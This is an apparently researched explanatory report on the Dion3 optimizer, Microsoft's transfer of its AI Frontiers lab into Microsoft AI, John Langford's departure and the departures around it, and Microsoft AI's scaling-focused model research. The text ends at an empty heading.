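In *Dion2*, Ahn, Amsel and Langford (2025) tried a much simpler method, which processes only a fraction of the rows at each step, usually those with the largest adjustments. The skipped rows keep accumulating adjustments until the optimizer picks them. Suppose a matrix has two rows and the optimizer picks one per step. Row A gains 3 units per step, row B gains 1, and the optimizer shrinks a row's total by 10% after picking it. The optimizer picks A at first, but A's total levels off near 30 while B's keeps growing, so it picks B for the first time at step 29. When Ahn and colleagues shrank every row's total, not just the picked rows',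 the results were much worse.

Choosing rows at random worked nearly as well as choosing the largest. With a quarter of the rows, a billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.635 after 100 billion tokens, slightly worse than the 2.623 it reached with full Muon. Ahn and colleagues called these results preliminary.

Dion3, which appeared in August 2026, keeps the row selection and speeds up the rest of the calculation. It can do much of the Newton-Schulz arithmetic on a small square matrix instead of the original rectangular one. For a matrix four times as wide as it is tall, this and a related saving cut the arithmetic by 58%. The small matrix is also symmetric, meaning its upper and lower halves mirror each other, so new chip-level code computes one half and copies it. The software also moves all matrices of the same shape between chips together to reduce the number of transfers.

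More of the paper covers making the method reliable than the mathematics behind it. The first version of the small-matrix method let tiny rounding errors grow until training failed, so the researchers had to restart the calculation after its second round. Another rounding problem made early versions of Dion3 perform worse than Muon.

### Dion3's speed and quality

Using a quarter of the rows, Dion3 cut the optimizer step for the seven-billion-parameter model from 361 milliseconds to 60. For a 14-billion-parameter model on eight newer chips, it cut the step from 154 milliseconds to 35. Dion3 is still slower than AdamW, taking about four times as long in the seven-billion-parameter test.

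Amsel and colleagues checked Dion3's quality by comparing it with NorMuon, a Muon variant that did slightly better than Muon in their early tests. They trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, and Dion3's loss was about 0.01 lower than NorMuon's. They then trained larger models on 10 billion tokens.

| Parameters | NorMuon loss | Dion3 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 2.269 | 2.257 |
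| 4 billion | 2.243 | 2.232 |
| 7 billion | 2.220 | 2.206 |
| 14 billion | 2.189 | 2.162 |

Amsel and colleagues had hoped only to match the slower method, so they were surprised to beat it. The billion-parameter result is fairly convincing because they tuned the step size for both optimizers, but they reused those step sizes for the larger models. At one billion parameters, doubling or halving NorMuon's step size raised its loss by 0.021 or 0.026, nearly as much as the 0.027 gap between the two optimizers at 14 billion. If the best step size for NorMuon changes as models grow, poor tuning could explain much of that gap.

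The larger runs were also very short. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens gets less than one token per parameter, while the product model in the first section would get more than 300. These experiments don't show whether Dion3 would keep its advantage over a run as long as the product model's.

The overall saving depends on how much of the training time the optimizer takes up. Amsel and colleagues estimated about 2% for Kimi K2 under favorable assumptions, and 17% for further training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 chips. If Dion3 made that part six times faster, total training time would fall by

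2% × (1 − 1/6) ≈ 1.7%

in the first case and about 14% in the second. The headline speedup is therefore real but easy to misread.

Outside researchers have taken up some of these ideas. One method, Trion, replaced Dion's approximation with a simpler one and performed better, which encouraged Langford's group to simplify further. Dion3 is free to download. Its authors, who include researchers from Princeton, Yale and New York University, do not name a company that has used it for a large model, but it had been public for less than four months by early December 2026.

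Dion3 is research that would make scaling cheaper, so it doesn't fit neatly into a choice between the two. Microsoft AI could try it without changing the design of its models, so it is easier to accept than NextLat. But if the division's training setup resembled Kimi K2's, the saving would probably be less than 2%.

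## How did AI Frontiers become part of Microsoft AI?

When Dion3 appeared in August 2026, Microsoft AI was the obvious place in the company to use it. Two years earlier, the division mostly ran consumer products, and an agreement with OpenAI limited the models Microsoft could train.

### From consumer products to frontier models

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the new division to employees in a memo, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024). Suleyman became its head, and Karén Simonyan, Inflection's chief scientist, took the same job at Microsoft. Nadella credited Simonyan with leading the development of several breakthroughs, including AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. At least one of the leaders from Inflection was therefore known for exploratory research.

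The division took over the teams behind Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, along with a generative AI group. Its research was supposed to serve consumer products. Nadella wrote that Microsoft would keep building on OpenAI's models, and he left Microsoft Research as it was.

He could hardly have given Suleyman a bigger job at the time, because Microsoft's deal with OpenAI barred the company from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) and Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) both mention this ban. The first also reports that the deal capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" for a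 company of Microsoft's size, though AI Frontiers' billion-parameter experiments were presumably far below it.

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft (2025) published new terms with OpenAI that let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models, including their designs and parameter values, through 2032. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI, a limit on computing power still applies until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. That limit is well above what the leading models of 2025 needed.

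Those rights may have made the New York group's work less attractive to Microsoft AI. A division that can study OpenAI's designs has less need to invent its own, because OpenAI has already paid to test its designs at full scale. But a company that wants to rely less on OpenAI has a reason to look for designs that OpenAI doesn't have.

That reason became somewhat stronger in April 2026, when Microsoft and OpenAI amended their deal again. Microsoft gave up its exclusive license, and OpenAI became free to sell all its products through other cloud providers. Microsoft could no longer count on OpenAI's models to set its cloud service apart, so a strong model of its own would be worth more.

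Suleyman announced the Superintelligence team on November 6, 2025, nine days after Microsoft published the new terms. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he described superintelligence as AI that far outperforms humans. He used "humanist" to mean that it should stay under human control and serve people. Simonyan became the team's chief scientist.

Suleyman (2025) wrote in *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* that the team started with a new cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips and was hiring for pretraining, later training, multimodal models, infrastructure and products. He told Axios that producing frontier models would probably take "a good year or two".

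### New leaders on both sides

On March 17, 2026, Nadella put Jacob Andreou, who had worked for Suleyman, in charge of Copilot and told Suleyman to concentrate on models. GeekWire reported that this effectively made superintelligence Suleyman's main job. Suleyman kept some influence over Copilot through a shared leadership team.

Nadella wrote in his memo, which Microsoft published with Suleyman's, that the models had to be useful in products, meet the needs of business customers and reduce the cost of goods sold. For an AI product, that is largely the cost of running the model. Nadella also wanted "the next set of research breakthroughs". Suleyman committed to delivering models over the next five years that would improve Microsoft's products and cut those costs.

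The New York group's work on cheaper training and more capable small models matched these aims quite well. If Langford is right about the division, its leaders were neglecting part of what Nadella had asked them to do. They may also have expected the breakthroughs to come from better data or larger training runs.

Microsoft AI was also hiring well-known researchers, including Ali Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, who all kept their university positions, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. Hajishirzi had led OLMo, a family of open language models. Farhadi, who now heads the Superintelligence team, talked to Foley in August about adapting Microsoft's own models to particular industries.

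Microsoft Research changed leaders in March too. GeekWire reported that Peter Lee, who had run it since September 2022, moved to a new scientific division and Igor Tsyganskiy replaced him. Tsyganskiy also remained Microsoft's chief information security officer. In a post about the appointment, he called foundational research essential to the company but put equal weight on turning advances into "real-world impact".

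Langford blamed Microsoft Research's leadership for failing to organize, but he did not name anyone. Lee led Microsoft Research when the lab began, and Tsyganskiy led it when the lab moved. Tsyganskiy was new to the role and had a second demanding job, so he might have struggled to keep the lab, or he might have been happy to see it go to a division that trains models for products. Nothing he has said publicly settles which is closer to the truth.

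### The move in September 2026

Microsoft moved the lab in early September and posted its notice on September 14. The notice ended with a promise of more "exciting news" soon, but Microsoft Research does not appear to have published any by early December.

In March, Microsoft published the memos that explained the Copilot reorganization, but it has published no comparable memo about AI Frontiers. It is therefore not publicly known what the staff were told, whether they could choose to stay in Microsoft Research, or how much warning they had. The notice also doesn't specify which part of Microsoft AI the lab joined. Its reference to "humanist superintelligence" suggests the Superintelligence team, but the whole division also uses that phrase as a slogan.

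Neither Microsoft nor Langford has publicly said who made the decision. Suleyman reports to Nadella, so a transfer from another division probably needed approval at or near Nadella's level. Suleyman could have asked for the lab, Tsyganskiy could have offered it, or Nadella could have wanted to bring Microsoft's model builders together. Langford's impression that Microsoft AI "did not really want us" makes it somewhat less likely that Suleyman asked for the lab, but he might have wanted the people who built agents and been less interested in the New York group.

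There is no public sign that Microsoft moved any other Microsoft Research lab at the same time. Langford worried that such transfers would "continue to happen", which could mean he knew of earlier ones, but he gave no examples.

That same month, on September 3, MediaPost's *Microsoft Changes Reporting Structure To Reflect Shift To AI* (2026) described the company's plan to report its financial results in two segments instead of three. The timing is weak evidence of a connection to the lab's move because these segments do not determine where researchers work, although the name of one, "Agents and Infra", sounds close to the lab's work.

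### Where the two accounts conflict

| Point | Microsoft Research's notice | Langford's post | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Dated September 14 | Early September | No |
| The lab | Now part of Microsoft AI | Over | Not if Langford meant the lab its founders had planned |
| Research | Same goal, for agents and models | Could not get new ideas seriously considered | Yes, on model research |
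| Fit | "Natural fit" | Incompatible philosophy | Yes, at least for the New York group |
| Consent | Not mentioned | Moved without consent | No, because only Langford discussed it |

Microsoft's notice and Langford's account conflict over research partly because Langford wrote later. Microsoft published the notice within about two weeks of the move, when its promise to pursue the same goal could only be a plan. Langford wrote in November about what had happened to him. Microsoft could have been sincere even if the plan soon failed for his group.

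Microsoft explained the "natural fit" by citing the division's interest in real problems and in AI that serves people, aims that almost any applied AI lab could share. Langford objected to how the division tried to improve its models, which Microsoft didn't discuss in the notice, so each could be right about the part of the fit they described.

The New York group worked on models, so on paper it suited Microsoft AI at least as well as the agent builders did. Since March, the division's main job had been to make models, while new agent products such as Copilot Tasks belonged to Andreou's organization. Langford's complaint nevertheless came from the New York group. Their shared subject probably made the difference in method harder to avoid, because both groups had ideas about how to train the next model and only one could decide.

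The list of achievements in the notice may also show which work Microsoft valued. It includes the lab's agents, small models and safety research, but not Next-Latent Prediction, any version of Dion or the full-bandwidth transformer. Readers would not learn from it that part of the lab was trying to redesign the transformer. However, whoever wrote the notice may have just chosen the best-known projects, and the latest two papers were only a month old.

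### The business case for the merger

Microsoft AI needed people who could build models, and AI Frontiers had about 50 staff with relevant skills. They could have started work quickly, since they already knew Microsoft's systems and had working code. Recruiting that many people from outside would have been slow and expensive.

Langford doubted that a new model design could reach users from Microsoft Research. His doubt is also an argument for the merger, because an executive who shared it could reasonably put the inventors in the division that trains the models.

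Sharing chips could help both groups even if Microsoft bought no new ones. A billion-parameter run that takes about 26 hours on the lab's own 64 chips would take about 3.3 hours on 512 chips from a shared pool, if the work divided evenly. It would use the same total number of chip-hours. When the lab had nothing to run, the division could use its 64 chips.

Microsoft AI might find it easier to make room for small experiments over time. In June 2026, Suleyman forecast that the computing power used to train frontier models would grow a thousandfold over three years, or about tenfold a year. If Microsoft AI's own supply grew that fast, an experiment that takes 1% of its chips today would take 0.1% next year. Tests on models as large as its products would not get easier in the same way, because the product models would grow too.

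The duplicated pipelines are a weaker argument for this merger. Even if one of the four pipelines Langford knew of belonged to Microsoft AI, combining it with the lab's would still leave three. The merger could make sharing worse if researchers at Microsoft Research lost access to the lab's code or if nobody maintained it for them. Microsoft has not said publicly whether either has happened.

### Langford's reply

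Langford thought the merger concentrated the two groups' efforts on the wrong thing. A shared pool of chips, for example, helps a researcher only if the people who control access to it approve the experiment, while a small lab with its own 64 chips can test an idea that its parent company dislikes.

The division's schedule might explain some of the resistance he met. In November 2025, Suleyman estimated that frontier models were a year or two away, which meant between November 2026 and November 2027. If pretraining takes three months, and further training and testing take another three, engineers would have to settle the design six months before release. For a model due in November 2026, that deadline would have passed in May 2026, four months before the lab arrived. The lab would have had about eight months to make its case if the model was due in November 2027.

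Eight months is enough for many small experiments and perhaps a few larger ones, so a team open to new designs could have started testing some in September. But a team trying to finish its first frontier model might reasonably have asked the newcomers to wait. Langford didn't mention such a request, and he may have seen enough in meetings to know that waiting wouldn't help.

Microsoft could also have gained several of the benefits without moving the lab. It could have lent AI Frontiers more chips, given both groups access to the same code and assigned a few engineers at Microsoft AI to test the lab's most promising designs. But the two divisions would have had to negotiate continually, and urgent product work might have kept taking priority over the lab's requests. A merger avoids that negotiation by giving one set of leaders the final say, which helps Microsoft if those leaders choose well.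 Langford thought they were choosing badly, and the merger removed the independence that had let his group pursue a different approach.

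## Who else left, and what remains of the group?

After describing his own exit, Langford wrote that every other member of the lab's founding leadership team "seems to have come to a similar conclusion", suggesting that they too had given up on the new arrangement. He did not name them or say what the conclusion was.

He probably meant that they had left or decided to leave, because the paragraph begins with his own departure. But the sentence before the remark is about people elsewhere who value research, so he could have meant only that his colleagues shared that view. "Seems" suggests he was partly guessing, though he had worked with these people for up to three years, so his guess deserves some weight.

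### The founding leaders

The earliest clue to the lab's founding leaders is Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024), which was named after the lab and published that January, three months after the founding. It lists Ece Kamar as managing director of AI Frontiers and Ahmed Awadallah as senior principal research manager. The other two speakers, Ashley Llorens and Sébastien Bubeck, held other posts in the company. Awadallah was therefore senior almost from the start and may well have been a founding leader. This is less certain for Saleema Amershi, another research manager, and Rafah Hosn, the group product manager, because the evidence of their roles comes from later.

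| Person | Role in the lab | Evidence about their position |
|---|---|---|
| John Langford | Co-founder, New York group | Left by November 6, 2026; named no new employer |
| Ece Kamar | Director | On the lab's page as director in mid-November 2026 |
| Saleema Amershi | Partner research manager | On a team page in early September 2026 |
| Ahmed Awadallah | Partner research manager | Co-author of the Fara1.5 paper in June 2026 |
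| Rafah Hosn | Group product manager | Podcast interview before the move |

Neither Langford nor EconoTimes gave a departure date or new employer for any of the other four. Any of them could have announced a move on a personal page or through a new employer.

Kamar's case matters most because she ran the lab. Langford implied that all the founding leaders had reached his conclusion, but nine days later, on November 15, EconoTimes reported that the lab's page listed her as corporate vice president and director. The listing is only weak evidence that she intended to stay, because she could have decided to leave but not yet gone, or the page could have been out of date. The page was not carefully maintained even before the move. In the version that Microsoft Research had online in July, the Fara link led to an announcement about Phi-4, and the Magentic-UI link led to an article about Magentic-One.

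Microsoft's *The Human-AI eXperiences (HAX) Team* covers researchers below the top level. At about the time of the move, it listed Amershi, Adam Fourney, Gagan Bansal, Victor Dibia, Neel Joshi, Vibhav Vineet and Hussein Mozannar. Fourney and Bansal are listed first on the Magentic-One paper, so the list includes some of the people most closely associated with the lab's agents. It doesn't show which of them stayed after the move.

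The Fara1.5 paper also lists Vineet and Mozannar among its 15 authors. Together, the paper and the team page list 20 people. Even if all 20 belonged to AI Frontiers, they would be less than half of a lab of about 50, so many people could leave without an outsider noticing.

If all the founding leaders did leave, coincidence would be a very poor explanation. Suppose 12% of a typical employer's staff leave each year, or 2% in two months. A lab of 50 would lose about one person between the move and Langford's post, so his exit alone would be unremarkable. If there were four other founding leaders, the chance that ordinary turnover would remove all of them in the same two months is

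0.02⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in six million. The real chance is higher because colleagues influence each other, but they would still almost certainly have had some reason in common. The move is the obvious candidate, although a run of good offers from other companies could have the same effect. Langford's remark would therefore be strong evidence that the merger went badly for the lab's leaders, if someone could confirm the names and dates.

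### Other departures from Microsoft

Turnover at Microsoft was unusual that year, and several well-known people left or announced that they would leave at about the same time as Langford. Peter Lee's departure is the easiest to connect with AI Frontiers by mistake, because he led Microsoft Research when the lab began and news of his departure came about a month after the lab moved. Stiffler (2026) reported it on October 1 in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*.

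By then, more than six months had passed since Lee ran Microsoft Research. He told Herrera (2026, *Microsoft's departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*) that he would become an AI adviser to the Formula 1 team, probably on a one-year contract with an option for a second. He expected to work on physics problems for the car, data sharing between departments, financial and predictive models, and how the sport's regulators might govern AI. Explaining the move, he said, "I have always wanted to be a racer." Herrera described his exit as part of a wave of departures as Nadella refocused the company on business customers and the cloud, but did not mention AI Frontiers.

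Ryan Roslansky, who oversaw LinkedIn and Office, and Frank X. Shaw, the chief communications officer, left in the same wave. Phil Spencer, who ran the gaming business, and Rajesh Jha, another senior executive, had retired earlier in the year. None of them worked on the kind of research Langford was defending.

Dave Citron left Microsoft AI in September to become chief product officer at Niantic Spatial, according to *Tech Moves* (Bishop, 2026). He had led products in the division, which AI Frontiers had just joined, but the timing alone is weak evidence that he left because of the merger.

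### The October buyouts

On October 26, Microsoft confirmed that about 60,000 employees, 27% of its workforce of 223,000, could take a voluntary exit offer (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*). Earlier in 2026, thousands of people had left through a voluntary retirement program and thousands more through a round of layoffs.

According to *Microsoft buyouts* (Stan, 2026), the October offer covered staff in the United States, Britain, Canada and India at level 70 or below on Microsoft's pay scale, and paid the same as standard severance. It gave employees until December to decide, and those who accept will leave on December 31. Langford had left by November 6, so he presumably did not take the offer.

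It is unclear whether AI Frontiers staff could take the offer, because Microsoft excluded some engineering teams. If they could, later departures would be harder to interpret. A researcher who disliked the move and had another job lined up would have good reason to stay until the end of December and collect the payment. Another might have been content in Microsoft AI but left for the money. Both would leave on the same day, so an outsider would have to rely on their own explanations to know which of them left because of the merger.

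The buyout offer may also explain how Langford's remark and Kamar's listing could both be accurate. By November 6, some founding leaders could have told Langford they were leaving but remained employees until the new year. This is speculation, and Langford did not mention the buyouts.

### AutoGen and Fara

The move probably changed little for companies that use the lab's software. *Microsofts KI-Labor AI Frontiers endet laut Mitgründer Langford* (Dobler, 2026) discusses what it means for firms that build with AutoGen. Microsoft had already replaced AutoGen with Agent Framework before the move, and firms that still use AutoGen can fix the open-source code themselves.

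Companies that use Fara can keep running the models Microsoft has released, but websites and competing models change quickly, so a browser agent that nobody updates will fall behind. Only people with the training pipeline, the imitation websites and enough chips can easily make a successor. Microsoft AI now has all of these if enough of the 15 authors have stayed.

Apart from the September notice, the lab's page at Microsoft Research is a poor guide to its current work. The mission, the three research areas and the description of how the lab works are the same as in July, so Microsoft apparently did not rewrite them for the lab's new situation. The description includes a commitment to publish research and contribute to open source. That commitment may still hold, but Microsoft made it when the lab belonged to a division that publishes nearly everything.

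The July page also makes Dion's absence from the notice slightly more significant. The page listed nine projects under past work, and the notice includes all of them except Dion and a 2026 paper called *Memento*.

### Papers and internships

New papers are a poor test of whether the research has continued, at least for the first few months. For example, Vineet co-authored *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, a paper on evaluating web agents. Microsoft Research dates it to April 2026, but COLM, the conference that accepted it, did not meet until October. A reader who saw it there might think the lab was still producing research in Microsoft AI, but the researchers had finished the work months before the move.

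The lab's total output will eventually be a better guide. By July 2026 its page held 266 items, including papers, software, videos and articles. If they all date from after the founding, that is

266 ÷ 33 months ≈ 8 items a month.

At that rate, three empty months would be very unusual for a healthy lab. But about six months pass between finishing a paper and presenting it, so publications could continue at nearly the normal pace into early 2027 even if everyone had stopped doing research in September. A decline after that could mean that research had stopped, but Microsoft AI might also let the researchers continue and publish less.

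The loss of internships, which Langford announced, should have a quicker effect. Interns did more than assist at AI Frontiers. Jayden Teoh, the first author of the paper on Next-Latent Prediction, did that work as an intern. Internships are among the cheapest ways to do exploratory research, since an intern costs a company little and can spend a summer on a risky idea without delaying a product. Langford did not explain the change. Microsoft AI may have refused to host interns, or too few people may have been left in New York to supervise them.

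### In what sense is the lab over?

The clearest loss is the lab's independence. AI Frontiers had always answered to the leaders of Microsoft Research, but its own researchers and managers largely decided what to work on. Langford could not get his ideas considered, which suggests that the New York group lost that control in Microsoft AI. The agent researchers may have kept more of it, particularly if Kamar still directs them and their plans suit the division.

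At least one of the group's original leaders has left, and perhaps nearly all of them have if Langford was right. A lab can usually carry on after losing one of several leaders, but if it loses them all, nobody senior is left who remembers why it made its choices or can defend them to the new division.

AI Frontiers' work on agents has a good chance of continuing, because Microsoft sells agents and has promised to pursue the research. Its work on new model designs has probably stopped or shrunk a great deal at Microsoft, since the most senior advocate for it left and, by his account, the division was not interested. But that work can continue elsewhere, because the papers are public and Dion3's university co-authors don't need Microsoft's permission to improve Dion3.

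There is little evidence that the lab has lost most of its staff. Langford did not say whether he had found places for his group in Microsoft AI, in Microsoft Research or at other companies, but at least some colleagues were still at Microsoft in November. They could keep working on agents together for years, though in a lab very different from the one its founders started.

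## Does Microsoft AI rely on scaling alone?

Five months before Langford described Microsoft AI's philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research", the division published *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report of more than 100 pages on how it builds models. The report describes experiments on model design, training data and reinforcement learning, and a philosophy in which scaling comes first. Langford was right about that priority, but "scaling-only" doesn't fit the work in the report.

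### What doubling buys

Researchers usually write the scaling law for language models as

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. (Nobody can be certain that "fog" comes next in the ferry sentence.) The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the curve to the losses of smaller models.

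Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made such laws well known in 2020 and recommended spending most extra computing power on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Their constants, rounded, are E = 1.7, A = B = 400, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For the hypothetical product model in the first section, the predicted loss is

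1.7 + 400/(3 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 400/(10¹³)^0.28 = 1.7 + 0.1096 + 0.0916 ≈ 1.901.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.901 |
| 60 billion | 10 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.878 |
| 30 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.885 |
| 60 billion | 20 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.862 |

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 0.023, which typically raises the probability of the right token by about 2%, for example from 25% to 25.6%. The next doubling lowers the loss by 0.018. With the text fixed at 10 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model could not reach a loss below 1.79, so a company that wants to keep scaling eventually needs more data too. Unlike doubling the data, doubling the parameters also makes every answer more expensive to produce.

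These gains sound too small to pay for, but small differences in loss can matter a lot. According to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 showing a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on its own test text. Its newest models were below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 was producing mathematical breakthroughs. (Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so these can't be set against the 1.901 above.)

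Improvement from scaling is predictable and doesn't depend on a particular researcher having a good idea. If the model disappoints, the company can still use the chips to serve customers.

### What the law leaves out

The scaling law's constants describe one design trained on one kind of text. A better design has a different curve, so a company can't use the law to decide whether to scale or look for new designs. Once someone has tested a new design, though, the law can show how much the old design would have to be scaled up to match it.

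The law also predicts only how well a model guesses text, which, as Faisal noted, does not measure what a finished chatbot can do. Two models that guess text equally well could differ greatly at booking ferries if only one had practiced using a timetable.

Microsoft AI encountered this gap when it chose the step sizes for its main training run. Engineers commonly shrink the steps to a hundredth of their peak size by the end of a run. Microsoft AI shrank them only to a tenth, because the model then performed better after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which it learns from scored attempts at problems. A team that looked only at the pretraining loss might have missed this benefit.

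### The models from 2025 to 2026

Microsoft AI introduced its first large text model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. It was trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission*. PromptHub reported that it ranked 15th on LMArena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A month later, Microsoft called those chips "a tiny cluster in the grand scheme of things" and was planning clusters six to ten times larger (Briefly's *Microsoft is making "significant investments" in training its own AI models*).

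MAI-1-preview and its successors use a design called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every parameter helps process every token. A mixture of experts splits some layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In MAI-Base-1, the pretrained model behind the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, the router picks 8 of 512 experts. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them, called its active parameters, on any one token.

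| Model | Announced | Active / total parameters | Chips | Loss on OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-1-preview | August 2025 | Not disclosed | About 15,000 H100s | Not reported |
| MAI-Base-1 | June 2026 | 35 billion / 1 trillion | 8,192 GB200s | 0.878 |
| MAI-Base-2 | October 2026 | 80 billion / 2.8 trillion | 16,000 GB200s | 0.819 |

MAI-Base-1's main pretraining run covered 30 trillion tokens, which took about

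6 × (3.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Microsoft AI got about 20% of the chips' peak speed, so the previous model's run needed about 18 days. MAI-Base-2 trained for 38 days on nearly twice as many chips, as Le Monde Informatique also reported in *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. Langford could fairly call this scaling, since it took about four times as many chip-days only four months after the previous model was announced.

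But size doesn't explain how MAI-Base-2 compares with its rivals. Suleyman told employees in October that it was better than the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and needed a quarter of the computing power, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese article based on Business Insider's reporting. In public a few weeks later, he said only that the two were "in the same ballpark", Faisal reported. Even matching the OpenAI model with a quarter of the computing power would take better design, data or training. Some of that advantage could have come from OpenAI, since Microsoft has rights to its models and Suleyman based the comparison on technical information about them.

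The finished products compete largely on price. According to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026), the division released seven models on November 17, including ones for live speech and for decisions. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that the programming model, MAI Code 2, reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the quality of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. A better model design could lower such prices further, so the division has a commercial reason to want one.

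MAI-Thinking-1 was strong for its size but did not lead the field. It scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* described it as "toe-to-toe" with Claude Opus 4.6 on the software tasks. But IntuitionLabs compared the companies' own figures and placed it behind both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

### How the division tests a new design

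Microsoft AI tests each change on a "scaling ladder", a series of models that share one design and range from 365 million to about 36 billion active parameters. The team trains several sizes with and without the change because the benefits of new designs and datasets "often diminish as the compute budget increases".

To compare results, the team fits a simpler scaling law to the existing design, with computing cost C in place of parameters and tokens:

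loss = A × C^(−α) + E.

It then calculates the change's efficiency gain:

efficiency gain = cost for the old design to reach the new design's loss ÷ cost of the new design.

If a new design reaches a loss of 2.40 with 10²¹ operations and the old one would need 1.3 × 10²¹ to reach the same loss, the efficiency gain is 1.3. Counting operations instead of hours helps new designs in this comparison, because engineers have often spent years speeding up the software for established ones. Microsoft AI gave this as its reason for usually counting operations, which suggests that the team is interested in new designs.

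Some of the team's questions were quite narrow, such as whether to put experts in every layer or every second layer. With one expert always switched on, the every-layer version had an efficiency gain of 1.03 measured by operations but only 0.82 measured by training time, so the team chose alternating layers.

Small improvements of this kind added up. Between the second and fourth generations of the design, the number of active parameters stayed at 23 billion while the efficiency gain rose to 1.69, meaning the older design would have needed 69% more computing power to reach the same loss. The best evidence against Langford's description is that the team made these improvements before enlarging the model to 35 billion active parameters.

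Many parts of the model came from other companies. Its attention pattern, in which five layers cover only the last 512 tokens for every layer that can cover the whole text, came from Google's Gemma 3. Nvidia supplied a method for compressing the data sent to the experts, and the tokenizer came from OpenAI.

Borrowing makes good business sense. If other companies publish their designs, Microsoft AI can test only the ideas that worked, without paying for the experiments that failed. But competitors can read the same papers, so borrowed ideas rarely give a company a lasting lead. A company also needs people who can tell which papers are worth testing, and researchers who invent designs are often good at that.

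### Why the New York group's ideas might fail the test

Next-Latent Prediction improved planning but raised the loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2.353 to 2.387. Under the rounded scaling law above, a standard model could reach that higher loss with about 28% less computing power. The method's efficiency gain would therefore be about 0.7, below the break-even value of 1.

A method that mainly improves planning might have trouble being adopted, because Microsoft AI ranks designs by their loss on nearly 40 collections of unseen text, and half of the overall score comes from code. The division had sensible reasons for using loss. Measuring it takes little compute, and tests that require answers can mislead when the models are small. For example, a small model may have learned a fact but fail a multiple-choice question about it because it hasn't yet learned how such questions work.

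Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-1 with AdamW, so Dion3 would not help the division just by being faster than Muon. To be adopted, it would have to reach a lower loss than AdamW for the same number of operations. Microsoft AI was being cautious in choosing AdamW, since Kimi K2's developers had already used Muon successfully.

That caution did not obviously hurt the model. MAI-Base-1 predicted unseen text better than Kimi K2, a model of similar size, on four tests. Among the models Microsoft AI compared, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better, and it has 1.4 times as many active parameters.

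### Data as a subject of research

Langford wrote that a scaling-only environment puts its main effort into data, and the technical report supports him on this point. The team trained several thousand small models to decide how much code, mathematics, web text and other material to use. The final mixture was 55% code. Training went through the best mathematics more than five times on average, but used only about half of the available general web text.

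One experiment compared two training mixtures, one with extra science and mathematics and the other about half code. In small models, the science mixture gave a lower loss on scientific text, as the team expected. The team then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, using about 20 trillion tokens. Partway through training, the code mixture overtook the science mixture, and it finished better even on science.

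Microsoft AI suspected two science sources with many near-duplicates. These sources made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the other. A small model could still learn from the repetitive material, but a larger one probably ran out of new things to learn from it. The result undermines the common assumption that a dataset that works better at small scale will also work better at large scale. It also shows why forecasts from small models are less reliable than the smooth curves make them look, at least when the data changes.

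The two large runs took about

2 × 6 × (2.3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations,

nearly as many as MAI-Base-1's main pretraining run. They would have paid for about 2,300 of the New York group's billion-parameter experiments at 400 billion tokens each. One of the runs may also have produced a usable model, so the whole amount wasn't necessarily the price of the experiment. Even so, this was research on a very large scale, though not the kind Langford wanted to do.

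The division's rules about data also fit poorly with some of AI Frontiers' work. Microsoft AI used no text written by language models in pretraining, and it did not train MAI-Thinking-1 on the output of other companies' models. It summed up the principle as "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". AgentInstruct and Fara both depended on examples generated with OpenAI's models, though the New York group's work on model design broke neither rule.

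### Reinforcement learning

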